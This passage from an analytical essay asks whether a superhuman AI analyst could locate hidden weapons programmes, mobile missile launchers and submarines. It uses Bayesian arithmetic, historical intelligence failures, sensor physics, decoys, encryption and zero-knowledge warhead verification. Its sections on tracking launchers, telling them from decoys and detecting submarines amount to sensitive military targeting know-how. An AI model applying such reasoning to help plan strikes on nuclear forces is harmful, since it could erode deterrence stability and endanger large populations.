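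Iraq also said that the tubes were for rockets, and CIA analysts called this a cover story. If Iraq would have said this whether or not it was true, the statement had a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not have changed the analysts' estimate. Official investigators later found that analysts had treated both confirming and contradictory facts as support for the centrifuge theory, though the arithmetic in the 10 percent example shows that both cannot support it.

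Almost all the information on Iraq's supposed mobile biological weapons plants came from one informant, code-named Curveball, who had made it up. Analysts gave his stories too much weight because they matched what they already believed. On chemical weapons, the Carnegie Endowment quotes a pre-war American assessment that there was "no reliable information" on whether Iraq was making or stockpiling them. Only a handful of Saddam Hussein's advisers knew about some of his decisions to destroy his stocks and halt his nuclear work. The lack of collected intelligence therefore limited what analysts could infer about whether Iraq had any weapons. The investigators blamed them less for their hypothesis than for hiding how little evidence supported it.

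A perfect reasoner might also have been wrong. Suppose that in the autumn of 2002 an analyst was 90 percent sure that Iraq had stockpiles, given its history of using and concealing such weapons. UN inspectors returned that November and made some 700 inspections in under four months without finding any. If they had an even chance of finding stockpiles that existed, this should have halved the odds that Iraq had them, from 9:1 to 9:2, which still leaves a probability of 82 percent. To bring it down to 50 percent, the inspectors would have needed an 89 percent chance of finding them. Better analysts would have discarded the tubes and Curveball, and would probably have been much less certain than the agencies were, but they could not have shown that Iraq had nothing.

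### Three thousand warheads

In 2011 a group of Georgetown University students led by Phillip Karber, a former Pentagon strategist, completed a three-year study of the tunnels in which China's missile forces hide their weapons. Chinese media had reported that the network was about 5,000 km long. The students read military publications, studied satellite images and searched hundreds of gigabytes of Chinese online material. Karber argued that so much tunnelling was hard to explain if China had only a few hundred warheads, and that the country might have as many as 3,000.

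The tunnels were real, but they were poor evidence that China had 3,000 warheads. A country with 300 warheads has at least as much reason to bury them as a country with 3,000, because it has fewer to spare in a surprise attack, so the likelihood ratio between the two hypotheses is about 1. Gregory Kulacki of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American campaign group, traced the figure of 3,000 to Chinese web pages that had copied a single internet post from 1995.

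Plutonium estimates counted strongly against the claim that China had 3,000 warheads. Independent estimates put China's weapon plutonium at about two or three tonnes, enough for 500 to 750 warheads at four kilograms each. An arsenal of 3,000 would need about 12 tonnes, so China would have had to hide most of its plutonium production as well as the warheads.

In 2012 the head of US Strategic Command, General Robert Kehler, said he believed China had several hundred warheads, not thousands. The Pentagon put the stockpile in the low 200s in 2020 and above 600 in 2024. Despite this rapid growth, the official figure is still about a fifth of the number Karber suggested for 2011. The official estimates could be too low, as Western estimates of Soviet warheads and uranium were. But the evidence outsiders already held in 2011 made 3,000 very unlikely, so the mistake was one of analysis.

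### Searching more hypotheses

A tireless analyst could produce many more claims like this one. Suppose an intelligence service checks 2,000 possibilities, each a particular kind of secret programme in a particular country, and five of them are real. It looks for a suspicious pattern that appears in 70 percent of the real cases and, by coincidence, in one in a thousand of the others. It should expect to find the pattern in three or four real programmes and in about two cases where no programme exists, so nearly two-thirds of its alarms would be correct.

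An AI system might instead check two million possibilities by considering every site, supplier and type of weapon separately. There are still only five real programmes, and it finds three or four of them, but now about 2,000 innocent cases also show the pattern. Only about one alarm in 570 is correct. To get back to two false alarms, the system would need a pattern a thousand times rarer among innocent cases, which is about 10 more bits of evidence for each hypothesis.

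Human analysts also make this mistake, because they search until something looks odd and then forget how much they searched. Two years after their broadly correct judgment on Sverdlovsk, American agencies concluded that Soviet allies were using Soviet-supplied poisons in Southeast Asia, where villagers reported a toxic "yellow rain". Investigators never substantiated the charge, and Meselson and other scientists found that the yellow spots were largely bee droppings. In 1982, a reader of the two accusations would have had trouble telling which was right.

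Optimists reply that a superhuman analyst would allow for the number of hypotheses it had tried, which Bayes' rule does automatically in principle. If five of two million possible programmes are real, each has starting odds of 1 to 400,000. The suspicious pattern multiplies those odds by 700, to about 1 to 570, which matches the share of alarms that are right. A calibrated analyst, whose claims made with 90 percent confidence are true 90 percent of the time, would report a long list of leads and make no accusation.

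That reply seems right as far as it goes, but the calibrated analyst that avoids false accusations also fails to identify the real programmes, because coincidences and real programmes produce the same evidence. It also has to know roughly how many real programmes there are and how often the pattern arises by coincidence. If it thought the coincidence happened once in 100,000 cases when the true rate was once in 1,000, it would announce secret programmes with 15 percent confidence instead of less than 1 percent.

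There is little published evidence on whether AI systems are calibrated on questions like these. Their good results in forecasting tournaments suggest that they handle probabilities well on questions that people choose in advance and can soon check. But in 2023 OpenAI reported that GPT-4's confidence on exam questions matched its accuracy well before the final stage of training and less well afterwards. No public test seems to have measured how many programmes an AI system invents when it is asked to search for hidden ones.

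Researchers could quite easily measure how often the system invents programmes. They could take shipping records, job advertisements and scientific papers from many countries and shuffle the names and dates to remove any real connections. Every programme the system then reported would be a false alarm, and its stated confidence in each would show how well it had allowed for coincidence.

Measuring how many real programmes the system finds is harder because history offers too few cases. If an analyst gives each of 3,000 candidates a one-in-a-thousand chance of being real, only about three should be, and far fewer than 3,000 suspected programmes have ever been confirmed or ruled out. A large state, however, knows its own secrets. It could give the system only the material about itself that foreigners can obtain, ask what the state was hiding, and check the answers against its list of classified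 programmes. If the system named many of them and few that did not exist, and its confidence matched its accuracy, then finding rivals' hidden programmes would probably depend much more on analysis, and less on collecting more evidence, than the cases of Stepnogorsk and Tarmiya suggest.

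## Mobile missiles and submarines

Physics can narrow down a weapon's design, but it does not determine where a missile launcher or submarine is. Information about location also goes out of date much faster than information about design. A truck-mounted launcher can move within the hour, and a submarine on patrol keeps moving for months.

### How quickly a sighting goes out of date

Suppose a satellite photographs a launcher that can drive at 40 km/h, and then nobody sees it for 30 minutes. It may have gone up to 20 km in any direction, so it could be anywhere in a circle of about 1,260 square kilometres. If each square kilometre is equally likely, the analyst has about 10 bits of uncertainty. For a speed v in kilometres per hour and a time t in hours since the last sighting, the number of bits is

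$$\log_2(\pi v^2 t^2)$$

| Time since last sighting | Area the launcher could be in | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 1.4 km² | 0.5 bits |
| 10 minutes | 140 km² | 7 bits |
| 30 minutes | 1,260 km² | 10 bits |
| 4 hours | 80,000 km² | 16 bits |

The area a target could have reached grows with the square of the time since it was last seen, so halving the gap between sightings removes 2 bits of uncertainty about its location. With sightings one minute apart, less than 1 bit remains, leaving an analyst almost nothing to infer.

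Satellites do not yet photograph or scan a target that often. Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, report that the company Planet's 21 SkySat camera satellites pass over a given target about six times a day, and that Planet plans up to 30 passes a day, or one every 48 minutes. Cameras also need daylight and fairly clear skies, which they have over land about 30 percent of the time. Radar works at night and through cloud. Pimpale, in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, puts the present gap between radar satellites over a region at about 30 minutes.

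An analyst who knows the roads can narrow the search within the circle. If the region has 250 metres of usable road per square kilometre, the circle contains about 315 km of road, and the uncertainty falls from 10 bits to about 8. An analyst who also knew the strength of every bridge might rule out all but one road, 20 km in each direction, which would leave about 5 bits. Without knowing the roads, the analyst would need a sighting about every five minutes to do as well. But knowledge of the roads reduces the uncertainty only once, and the crew still decides which way to turn, so only frequent sightings can bring the uncertainty close to zero.

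The sighting also has to stay useful until a warhead arrives. A land-based missile takes up to 30 minutes to fly between the United States and Russia or China, so a launcher that kept driving could again be anywhere within an area of 1,260 square kilometres.

Crews can sit in a shelter during each satellite pass and drive between passes. Pimpale points out that this fails once the gaps between passes get close to zero, and that a covered road works better. Fine metal mesh blocks radar, and fabric over the mesh blocks cameras. He thinks an army could cover a few hundred miles of remote road within months. In a 300-mile covered network, uncertainty about a missile's position stays at about 9 bits however often satellites pass, because every position produces the same image. He adds that satellites might detect engine exhaust through the mesh until the army sealed the tunnels.

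Watching a whole country continuously is still expensive. According to Fetter and Sankaran, a 2007 US Congressional Budget Office study of radar satellites for tracking mobile launchers estimated that seeing a given area 75 percent of the time would take 88 satellites at about $1 billion each. Small commercial radar satellites now cost $5–10 million, but each surveys roughly a hundredth as much ground. Matching the 88 would take about 8,800 of them and cost $44–88 billion, at best about half the earlier price.

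### One launcher among a million vehicles

A satellite that sees a long truck has not yet found a launcher. Fetter and Sankaran warn that an algorithm which mistook only 0.01 percent of other vehicles for launchers could still produce about 100 false targets for every real one. The figure implies about a million other vehicles for each launcher. A detection that is 10,000 times more probable for a launcher than for another vehicle then gives

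$$\frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000} \times 10{,}000 = \frac{1}{100}$$

To reach even odds, the analyst needs evidence that raises the odds by another factor of 100, perhaps an escort of guard vehicles or a turn-off that leads only to a military site. A superhuman analyst could plausibly find such clues in images that people had already looked at.

Frequent observation also makes identification easier. If a radar follows a vehicle from the gate of a missile garrison, the analyst needs to identify it only once. With one heavy truck per five square kilometres, about 250 trucks could be the launcher after a 30-minute gap in tracking. After a one-minute gap, there is usually no other truck close enough to be mistaken for it.

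An analyst who relies on recognition also needs to know how accurate it is. Fetter and Sankaran describe a US Air Force program that learned to recognise missiles from images taken at an oblique angle. When the Air Force tested it on images taken from nearly overhead, it was right 25 percent of the time but reported 90 percent confidence. An analyst who trusted that confidence figure would have overstated the odds by a factor of 27. The test dates from 2021 or earlier, and current systems are probably much better with unfamiliar angles. But they could still be overconfident when a rival's launchers look different from those in the training images.

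### A submarine against the noise of the sea

Light and radio waves barely penetrate seawater, so navies mostly search for submarines by sound. A submarine's pumps, propeller and hull all make noise. If that noise spreads evenly, the power reaching a hydrophone (an underwater microphone) falls with the square of the distance, while the background noise from wind, waves and ships is much the same wherever the hydrophone is. Beyond some distance, the submarine is quieter than the background.

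A sound weaker than the noise can still be detectable, because weak evidence adds up. Suppose the submarine makes a featureless hiss whose power at the hydrophone is a fraction s of the noise. If the listener knows exactly how loud the noise is, then n independent samples of the sound will on average give

$$\ln(\text{likelihood ratio}) \approx \frac{n s^2}{4}$$

in favour of a submarine that is really there. Take s as one hundredth, and a band of frequencies 100 hertz wide, which supplies 200 independent samples a second. Ten minutes of listening gives 120,000 samples and a typical likelihood ratio of about 20. At twice the distance the signal is four times weaker, and the same ten minutes gives a ratio of only 1.2.

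No software can improve on those figures, because they already assume perfect use of the recording. The listener could regain the ratio of 20 at the greater distance by listening for 160 minutes, 16 times as long. In that time a submarine moving at 5 knots, a slow patrol speed, would have gone about 25 km.

Better processing can help a great deal when the signal has some structure. If the same sound came from a pump that hummed at one steady pitch, all its power might lie within a tenth of a hertz, where it would be ten times stronger than the noise and the right filter would pick it out easily. Navies have used such filters for decades, and submarine designers mount machinery on cushions to suppress the hum.

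Knowing the noise level more precisely also helps. The calculation assumed that the listener knew it exactly, but it varies many times over with weather and shipping. A 1 percent rise could be a submarine or a slightly stronger breeze, and a listener who can't predict the noise to within 1 percent can't tell which, however long the recording. An AI system that modelled the wind and every passing ship might predict the noise much more closely, and so learn more from recordings that navies already have, but nobody has published an estimate of how much more.

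Pimpale thinks AI could eventually expose submarines, and he expects machine learning to extend the range of sonar. But he suspects submarines would keep their advantage if only signal processing improved.

Navies do not publish how far away their hydrophones can detect a modern missile submarine. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Winter-Levy says that nuclear submarines are sometimes so hard to detect that they collide. A British and a French missile submarine collided in the Atlantic in February 2009.

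Submarines were once much easier to find. According to Pimpale, the United States listened for Soviet submarines with hydrophones on the seabed between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, where they had to pass to reach the Atlantic. A layer of deep water carried their sound for hundreds of miles. The hydrophones gave a rough position, and American ships, aircraft and submarines then narrowed it down. When longer-range missiles let Soviet submarines stay near home, the Americans towed hydrophones behind ships and tapped Soviet naval cables. A commander of the US Pacific Fleet in the mid-1980s said "we could do a body count and know exactly where they were". That success depended mostly on noisy boats, geography and new ways of collecting evidence. In 2018 a retired naval intelligence officer said the United States could not count on finding even China's missile submarines in a crisis.

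### Other ways to find a submarine

Active sonar sends out a pulse and listens for the echo, so a silent submarine doesn't escape it, though the pulse gives away the searching ship. Other sensors look for the submarine's magnetism, gravity or wake. The published figures are rough:

| Method | Published range or limit | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Low-frequency active sonar | 50–100 km | Pimpale |
| Conventional magnetic sensor | a few hundred metres | Fetter and Sankaran |
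| Superconducting magnetic sensor | a few km, perhaps 10 km at the theoretical limit | Fetter and Sankaran |
| Gravity sensor | about 300 metres | Fetter and Sankaran |
| Laser from a satellite | submarines less than 200 metres deep, no cloud | Pimpale |
| Radar from a satellite, looking for waves | nothing from a submarine 100 metres deep at 5 knots | Fetter and Sankaran |

A submarine's magnetic field falls with the cube of the distance, so a sensor a thousand times more sensitive reaches only ten times as far. The Earth's field also fluctuates by much more than the smallest change the best sensors can detect, so the searcher has to subtract those fluctuations first.

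Lasers have a similar difficulty. In the clearest ocean water, blue light loses about 2 percent of its strength per metre, so about one part in 3,000 survives a trip of 200 metres down and back. In coastal water that absorbs 10 percent per metre, less than one part in a billion billion would survive the same trip. Pimpale says China is working on a system to reach 500 metres.

He differs most from Fetter and Sankaran on radar. He expects satellites to detect the wakes of submarines, particularly fast ones, in shallow home waters. They say that even a fast submarine near the surface raises waves of only 10 to 20 centimetres, which a satellite could detect only in its most detailed mode, and only if its operators already knew where to point it.

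These ranges are small compared with the ocean. American submarines carry missiles that fly 10,000 km, so they can patrol almost 300 million square kilometres and still reach targets in Russia. Locating one to the nearest square kilometre would take 28 bits of information. Fetter and Sankaran calculate that covering this area continuously would take millions of sensors with a range of 5 km. Sweeping it once a day would take 10,000 drone aircraft or 100,000 underwater vehicles. A submarine moving at 5 knots could be anywhere in 155,000 square kilometres a day after a sweep found it, and locating it again would take 17 bits.

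Russian and Chinese submarines are easier to locate because both countries keep them in defended waters close to home. If such a "bastion" covers a million square kilometres, knowing that provides about 8 of the 28 bits needed to locate a submarine, even without sonar data. But a foreign navy can't freely place sensors there, and sound doesn't travel as far in the shallow water.

### Better inference or better sensors

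Published arguments about whether AI will expose these weapons often conflate the claim that AI will interpret evidence better with the claim that it will help states gather more.

Winter-Levy sees the most room for better inference about mobile launchers. The United States probably has more satellite images and intercepts than its analysts can digest, and China's parades of launchers through Beijing provide pictures for training AI. He thinks AI could shrink the search area by orders of magnitude. He accepts that AI could combine faint traces of submarines from many kinds of sensor, but he doubts that it could track several boats continuously through the noise. He also argues that using new sensors to make even part of the ocean transparent would take an enormous number of underwater vehicles, most of which have little endurance. He and Lalwani expect cheap countermeasures, such as netting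 over roads and faster trucks, unless AI advances too fast for rivals to adapt.

Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that a large lead in AI could make mobile missiles and submarines findable. The article, published by AI Frontiers, is a shorter version of his technical analysis and takes the same position. His case rests mostly on the price of sensors. He argues that by the mid-2030s AI could do most of the design, engineering and paperwork in aerospace and cut the cost of military hardware about tenfold. The leading state could then afford fleets of radar and laser satellites, with underwater drones to follow whatever they found. He estimates that it could set up a system for finding submarines in two to four years. He thinks a state could build the satellites for finding missile launchers now, without any lead in AI.

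Fetter and Sankaran are sceptical of using machine learning to recognise a capable opponent's launchers, partly because of false alarms. They think hundreds or thousands of small radar satellites could watch the ground persistently and, together with drones, might make mobile missiles and bombers vulnerable, but that quantum sensors would not make the oceans transparent. They expect a technically advanced and determined state to be able to protect its forces.

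Doubts about whether mobile launchers would survive an attack predate the AI debate. In *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles* (2007), Li concluded that China's DF-31 missiles might not survive an attack by the huge American arsenal, though he questioned whether the radar satellites then being planned could track them persistently. FPRI's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020) describes the major powers' growing ability to destroy moving targets on land.

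None of these writers claims that a better analyst could find today's submarines in today's recordings. They disagree about how cheaply a leading state could build sensors and how soon its rival could adapt, which are questions about collection much more than analysis. The rival would probably have some warning, since satellites and underwater fleets are hard to hide. Pimpale suggests that a state might disguise a radar network as an upgrade to communications satellites, but admits that the secret might get out. He also expects a new class of submarine to take at least five to seven years to build even with AI's help, longer than he estimates for the search system. Tom Stefanick, in a paper that Pimpale and Winter-Levy both cite, finds that over the next 20 years new technology will help missile submarines more than those who hunt them.

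### Every weapon at the same moment

As calculated earlier, partial evidence limits the chance of naming all ten launchers' shelters. When the launchers move, all ten locations must also be correct at the same time. If a state observes each launcher 90 percent of the time, independently of the others, it observes all ten at once 35 percent of the time. At 67 percent, the best coverage of moving vehicles in the Congressional Budget Office's main design, it observes all ten at once 2 percent of the time.

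Fetter and Sankaran checked hourly weather records for 2021 at two American submarine bases and two bomber bases. Camera satellites could have seen all four bases at once in only 64 of the year's 8,760 hours, or 0.7 percent. That is about what one would expect from four places that are each visible 30 percent of the time, independently of one another.

A patient observer could wait for one of those 64 hours. Pimpale makes this point about laser satellites, which need clear skies over the ocean. But to recognise such an hour, the observer must know how many weapons there are. An analyst who has found ten launchers cannot be sure that there is no eleventh, and past estimates of other countries' arsenals have been wrong by far more than 10%. An AI system that reports finding every weapon must be right about the count as well as the locations.

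In peacetime, according to Pimpale, Russia and China normally keep their intercontinental launchers in garrisons whose locations are known, so an attacker would have to find only a few submarines at sea. If it could locate each of three submarines 70 percent of the time, it would know where all three were at once about a third of the time. Pimpale thinks an attacker might need to find only most of the submarines if its missile defences could stop the missiles the others fired, but he calls today's defences grossly inadequate. The United States has 44 interceptors for its whole territory, and each has about a 55 percent chance of hitting.

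### Habits last longer than sightings

A launcher's location may be out of date in minutes, but the habits of the unit that operates it can last for years. A superhuman analyst might gain most from studying those habits, because evidence of them accumulates and much of it is already in archives. Planet's smallest satellites photograph the whole Earth every day at a resolution of 4 metres. At that resolution, a launcher more than 20 metres long covers about five or six pixels, enough to show that something long was there but not what it was. Thousands of these images, though, might show which forest clearings long vehicles keep returning to.

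Suppose a missile regiment has 200 parking sites. If a launcher is equally likely to be at any of them, the uncertainty about its location is 7.6 bits. If years of images show that the launchers spend 80 percent of their time at 20 of the sites, the uncertainty falls to about 5.7 bits. The analyst gains about 2 bits, as much as from halving the time between sightings, and keeps that gain after the launcher moves.

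Launcher crews need food, fuel and relief, and the vans that bring them may be easier to see than the launcher. If a van with a fresh crew takes one of four roads out of the garrison, and the sites are divided evenly among those roads, seeing which road it takes gives the analyst another 2 bits of information about the launcher's location. If the launchers transmit by radio at regular times, satellites can use the signals to locate them. Pimpale suggests collecting footage filmed by drivers on public roads, from social media or by hacking, though he expects only scattered sightings.

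Submarine crews' habits can also reveal patrols. In January 2025 Le Monde reported that sailors at Île Longue, the base of France's missile submarines, had logged their runs on the fitness app Strava. When several of them recorded no runs for weeks and then resumed, the gap showed when a submarine had been on patrol. Photographs of the piers can show how many boats are away. An analyst could use such evidence to work out how many submarines to look for and when each one left, but a boat travelling at 5 knots could be more than 1,500 km from port after a week.

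Crews that chose every move at random would leave no habits for an analyst to study, but few units are likely to be that disciplined in ordinary times, when the nearest site is convenient and nobody is hunting them.

In a crisis, a regiment may drive to sites it has never used, and a navy may send out submarines that normally stay in port. Fetter and Sankaran note that a state might not practise all its countermeasures in peacetime, so its rival could not check whether its own tracking methods would still work against them. The analyst's best data would then come from ordinary nights, when most launchers were in garrison.

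## Deception, encryption and decoys

A missile regiment can hide from its rival in a crisis by driving to unfamiliar sites, and it can mislead the rival by leaving inflatable launchers at its usual ones. The first is denial, which the CIA's history of the subject defines as anything that blocks or degrades an opponent's collection of intelligence. The second is deception, which means manipulating what the opponent collects or concludes, sometimes with true information chosen to mislead.

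Denial leaves analysts uncertain, while deception can make them confident and wrong. Entropy measures how uncertain an analyst is, not how accurate. With one launcher in 64 shelters, the analyst starts with 6 bits of uncertainty. Suppose the launcher is in shelter 17, but a false trail leads the analyst to put 90 percent on shelter 5 and spread the other 10 percent evenly over the rest. The entropy falls to about 1.1 bits, an apparent gain of nearly 5 bits, but the analyst's probability for the correct shelter has dropped from 1 in 64 to 1 in 630.

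Macdonald and Kemp (2018), in *Quantifying Privacy in Nuclear Warhead Authentication Protocols*, propose a measure that does register it:

$$\text{learning} = \log_2 \frac{\text{probability of the truth after the evidence}}{\text{probability of the truth before it}}$$

By this measure the analyst has lost 3.3 bits. Macdonald and Kemp prove that a single observation can mislead, but that observations help on average if the analyst knows exactly how probable each one is under each possible truth. A deceiver tries to make the analyst wrong about those probabilities.

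### One launcher among a hundred

An army parks one real launcher among 99 decoys. If the decoys are perfect, every observation is as likely for a decoy as for the real launcher, so any analyst who picks one vehicle will be right 1 percent of the time.

Real decoys have flaws. Say that a launcher's engine always looks warm to an infrared camera, and that one decoy in ten does too. A warm engine then has a likelihood ratio of 10. Each further cue of that strength multiplies the odds by 10 again, if the cues are independent:

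| Cues found on the vehicle | Odds that it is real | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1:99 | 1% |
| 1 | 10:99 | 9% |
| 2 | 100:99 | 50% |
| 3 | 1,000:99 | 91% |

The probability that a vehicle passing all three tests is the launcher could be 91 percent or 9 percent, depending on how the flaws are distributed among the decoys. If the three flaws fall on decoys at random, about ten decoys pass the first test, one passes the first two, and probably none passes all three. The army could instead build ten good decoys, each with a heater, the right weight and a radio that answers calls, and 89 cheap ones with none of these. The first cue then eliminates all the cheap decoys, and the other two eliminate nothing. The launcher is one of eleven remaining vehicles, so the probability stays at the 9 percent it reached after the first cue.

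Flaws that every decoy shares help the analyst. If one workshop built all 99 decoys with the wheels a few centimetres too close together, a single good measurement identifies the real launcher.

The analyst's skill therefore affects which decoys the army should buy. If the analyst can't use any of the cues, the chance of a correct pick is 1 percent with 99 cheap decoys and 10 percent with nine perfect ones. If the analyst can use all three, the chance is still 10 percent with the perfect decoys but rises to 91 percent with the cheap ones. An army that chose its decoys to fool human analysts could be badly exposed if a better analyst read the same images.

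The adversary could instead disguise the real launcher. One insulating blanket that makes it as cold as a poor decoy costs less than heaters for ninety-nine decoys. Geist and Blumenthal (2019), in *Military Deception*, suggest doing the same with radio by adding signs of forgery to genuine signals.

### Geist's two arguments

The fullest case that AI will not expose hidden forces is *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (2023), by the RAND researcher Edward Geist. He begins with a series of failed predictions. In 1996, for example, the US Air Force's chief of staff said that in the first quarter of the new century it would become possible to find, track and target anything that moves on the Earth's surface. That period has ended, and no state can do this. Geist thinks theoretical computer science explains these failures and that they will persist as the technology matures. *More Data Is Not the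 Answer* (Lin, 2025), a largely admiring review by a Stanford researcher, sets out Geist's two reasons and qualifies one of them.

Evidence about an adversary may be unreliable. Enemy agents plant reports, sensors break and observers make mistakes. An analyst needs a theory of which items to discount but can't derive one from the items alone, because any evidence about their reliability may be unreliable too. Suppose two informants have contradicted each other for years, and the record fits equally well whichever of them is lying. Even a superhuman analyst couldn't tell from that record which one it is.

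However, a single photograph that the adversary could not have staged would settle which informant to believe. Geist's regress goes on forever only if the adversary can influence every source. The analyst can start from physics, its own cameras and records older than the deception, and a superhuman analyst could probably infer more from these than people do. The argument shows that an analyst needs background knowledge to interpret evidence, but it doesn't establish how much the analyst has.

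Geist's other reason is that the calculation may be too large. An analyst wants to know which arrangement of forces would produce all the data, and many arrangements are usually possible. More sensors rule some of them out but also add to the calculation, which Geist argues can grow faster than anyone can add computers.

Tracking ten identical launchers across a series of photographs is a simple example. There are 3.6 million ways to match the launchers in the first photograph with those in the second, and each further photograph multiplies the number of possible histories by 3.6 million. A fast method always finds the best match between two photographs, but for three or more, computer scientists know of no method that is guaranteed to be fast in every case.

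Lin replies that such results concern the worst case. If the launchers are 50 km apart and the photographs are a minute apart, only one match is plausible and any computer can find it. A designer who knows the problem well might be able to show that the hard cases never arise in practice.

This is harder to apply to missile launchers, because their crews help to choose the case the analyst faces. They could drive all ten into one large depot and send them out through different gates. If nobody saw inside, no amount of computation could show which launcher left by which gate. A hider who can make the computation hard can usually make the answer impossible to recover, often for less money. For finding a small number of weapons, the argument from unreliable evidence seems to matter much more than the argument from complexity.

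Lin also points out that approximate answers take far less computation than exact ones. Some methods guarantee a match whose score is within, say, a factor of two of the best possible. That is useful to a commander in the field, but much less useful to someone planning to destroy every launcher at once, because a match that scores almost as well as the best one may still pair every launcher with the wrong dot.

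Extra data don't harm an analyst who can ignore them. For example, an analyst with too little computing power to use a third photograph still has the first two.

### What encryption guarantees

Decoys hide a launcher by making other things look like it. Encryption hides a message more thoroughly, but how strongly it guarantees secrecy depends on the method.

The one-time pad adds a random number to each symbol of the message, and the receiver, who has the same list of random numbers, subtracts them. Suppose the message uses digits from 0 to 7, and counting restarts at 0 after 7. If the hidden digit is 4 and the pad digit is 5, the total is 9, which becomes 1. An eavesdropper who sees the 1 knows that the hidden digit could be 0 with a pad digit of 1, or 1 with a pad digit of 0. Every possible hidden digit has exactly one pad digit that would produce the 1, and all pad digits are equally likely.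 The likelihood ratio between any two messages is therefore exactly 1, so even an analyst of unlimited ability ends with the same beliefs about the message as before.

This holds only if the pad is truly random, as long as the message, secret and never used twice. In 1942 the Soviet Union printed some pages of its pads in duplicate. When two messages share a pad, subtracting one encrypted message from the other cancels the pad and leaves the difference between the original messages. American codebreakers eventually read parts of about 3,000 Soviet messages, many of them from spies. The pad also doesn't hide when somebody transmitted, for how long or from what direction, so a launcher crew with perfect encryption can still give away its position by transmitting.

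Pads are cumbersome, so most traffic uses ordinary ciphers, which scramble long messages with a short key. A key of 128 binary digits has about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$ possible values, and a machine that tried a billion billion per second would need about ten trillion years to try them all. Yet English is so repetitive that about forty intercepted letters contain enough information, in principle, to identify the one key that turns them into sensible text.

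In Xu and colleagues' terms, encrypted traffic has nearly complete mutual information with the original message but provides about zero usable information. This protection could fail against a superhuman analyst, because nobody has proved that there is no shortcut to trying the keys. If a shortcut exists and the analyst finds it, decades of recorded traffic could become readable without new intercepts. The shortcut could not help the analyst read messages encrypted with a properly used one-time pad.

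### Missiles that stopped talking

Encryption ended much of the telemetry analysis that Brandwein's colleagues had done, and the superpowers spent years arguing over its use. SALT I, their 1972 agreement on missile numbers, barred deliberate concealment that impeded verification but didn't mention telemetry. In December 1978, while the US Secretary of State was negotiating the next agreement, the Soviet Union encrypted data from a test of its heaviest missile, the SS-18, according to *Soviets Push Telemetry Bypass*.

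The SALT II treaty of 1979, in the passage Bernard reproduces, let each side transmit its test data however it liked, encrypted or not, except where this impeded verification of the treaty. The Los Angeles Times (1986) described the wording as a broad compromise. Moscow had argued that the United States did not need test data to check the treaty's limits, and Washington was unwilling to reveal all of its own test data.

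In a letter to Congress (Reagan Library, 1984), the Reagan administration declared that Soviet encryption violated SALT II, which the United States had never ratified. The main worry was a new missile, the SS-X-25. SALT II allowed each side one new type, and the Soviet Union had already tested one, but Moscow described the SS-X-25 as a modernised SS-13. *Violating SALT*, published by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think-tank that was pressing the case against Moscow, put the encrypted share of the missile's test data at more than 90 percent.

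Telemetry could have shown whether the SS-X-25 was new enough to break the rules, since Brandwein's methods gave the proportions of a missile's stages. Once the Soviet Union encrypted the data, American analysts had little evidence on this question beyond the encryption itself, which was a weak clue. A state that was cheating would encrypt, but so would a state that kept to the limits and did not want foreigners to know how well its missile worked. If an honest Soviet Union would have encrypted half the time and a cheating one always, the likelihood ratio in favor of cheating was 2.

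The START treaty of 1991 settled the dispute by restricting encryption and requiring each side to give the other tapes of everything its missiles broadcast during specified tests. In effect, the agreement let competent analysts again answer a question that had become unanswerable.

### Proving a match without showing the warhead

Arms control has a harder version of the same problem. A state that agrees to dismantle warheads must show inspectors that the warheads are real, since it might otherwise dismantle fakes and keep the originals. But any measurement that can identify a warhead would normally reveal something about its design, and a superhuman analyst might work out a good deal from a few such readings.

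In *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* (2012), Glaser, Barak and Goldston proposed a way around this. They adapted the zero-knowledge proof from cryptography, which convinces someone that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. In their example, Alice has two small bags with the same number of marbles and wants to convince Bob that they match without telling him the number.

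1. Alice prepares ten pairs of buckets. For each pair she picks a large random number and puts that many marbles in both buckets.
2. Bob chooses nine pairs, counts the marbles and checks that the two buckets in each pair match.
3. Alice empties one bag into each bucket of the tenth pair.
4. Bob counts both buckets. If the totals are equal, the bags held equal numbers.

Bob does not learn how many marbles were in the bags, because he doesn't know how many were already in the buckets. If the bags differ, Alice can cheat only by rigging one pair of buckets to make up the difference, and this works only if Bob happens to leave that pair for last, a one-in-ten chance. Her chance of getting away with it in three rounds, with fresh buckets each time, is one in a thousand.

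In the warhead version, the inspector has a reference warhead, or template, that both sides accept as genuine. A beam of neutrons passes through it onto a grid of detectors, and an identical beam passes through the warhead under inspection onto another grid. The owner has preloaded both grids with the same random counts, which act as a one-time pad. Each grid by itself looks random. Subtracting one grid from the other cancels the pad, and if the two objects match, only statistical noise remains.

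This method deliberately uses the effect that made duplicating the pads a mistake. Reusing a pad reveals only the difference between two messages, and here the difference is exactly what the inspector is entitled to know. In computer simulations, Glaser and colleagues found that removing 800 grams of plutonium from the test object produced a visible pattern. A mismatch does reveal something about the objects, which gives the owner another reason not to cheat.

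*A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (*Nature*, 2014) emphasises that the equipment never measures the secret, so nobody has to hide it afterwards. That result rested on calculations. *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016) reported an experiment with a method that could confirm two objects were identical without revealing their shape or composition. The detectors record neutrons as bubbles and contain no electronics to tamper with. *Experimental Demonstration of a Physical Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification* describes one such demonstration, which compared arrangements of steel and aluminium cubes.

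The mathematics protects the design from an inspector of any intelligence, but only if the equipment behaves as the mathematics assumes. Alexander Glaser told Physics World that he needed to find out whether someone could tell a fresh bubble from a preloaded one. If they could, the pad would no longer hide the design, and a sharper analyst would be more likely to notice the difference.

A match also proves only that the two objects are alike. *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017) notes that all such methods depend on the template being authentic. If the owner substitutes a fake template, fakes that match it will pass. Sandia National Laboratories (2015), reviewing the proposal, noted that inspectors would have to keep track of the reference warhead continuously between visits.

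*Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) describes a software counterpart that would let states prove their warhead records comply with a treaty without disclosing sensitive operational details. It uses digital commitments, which work like sealed envelopes. Its security depends partly on calculations that nobody knows how to do quickly, so in that respect it resembles an ordinary cipher more than a preloaded detector.

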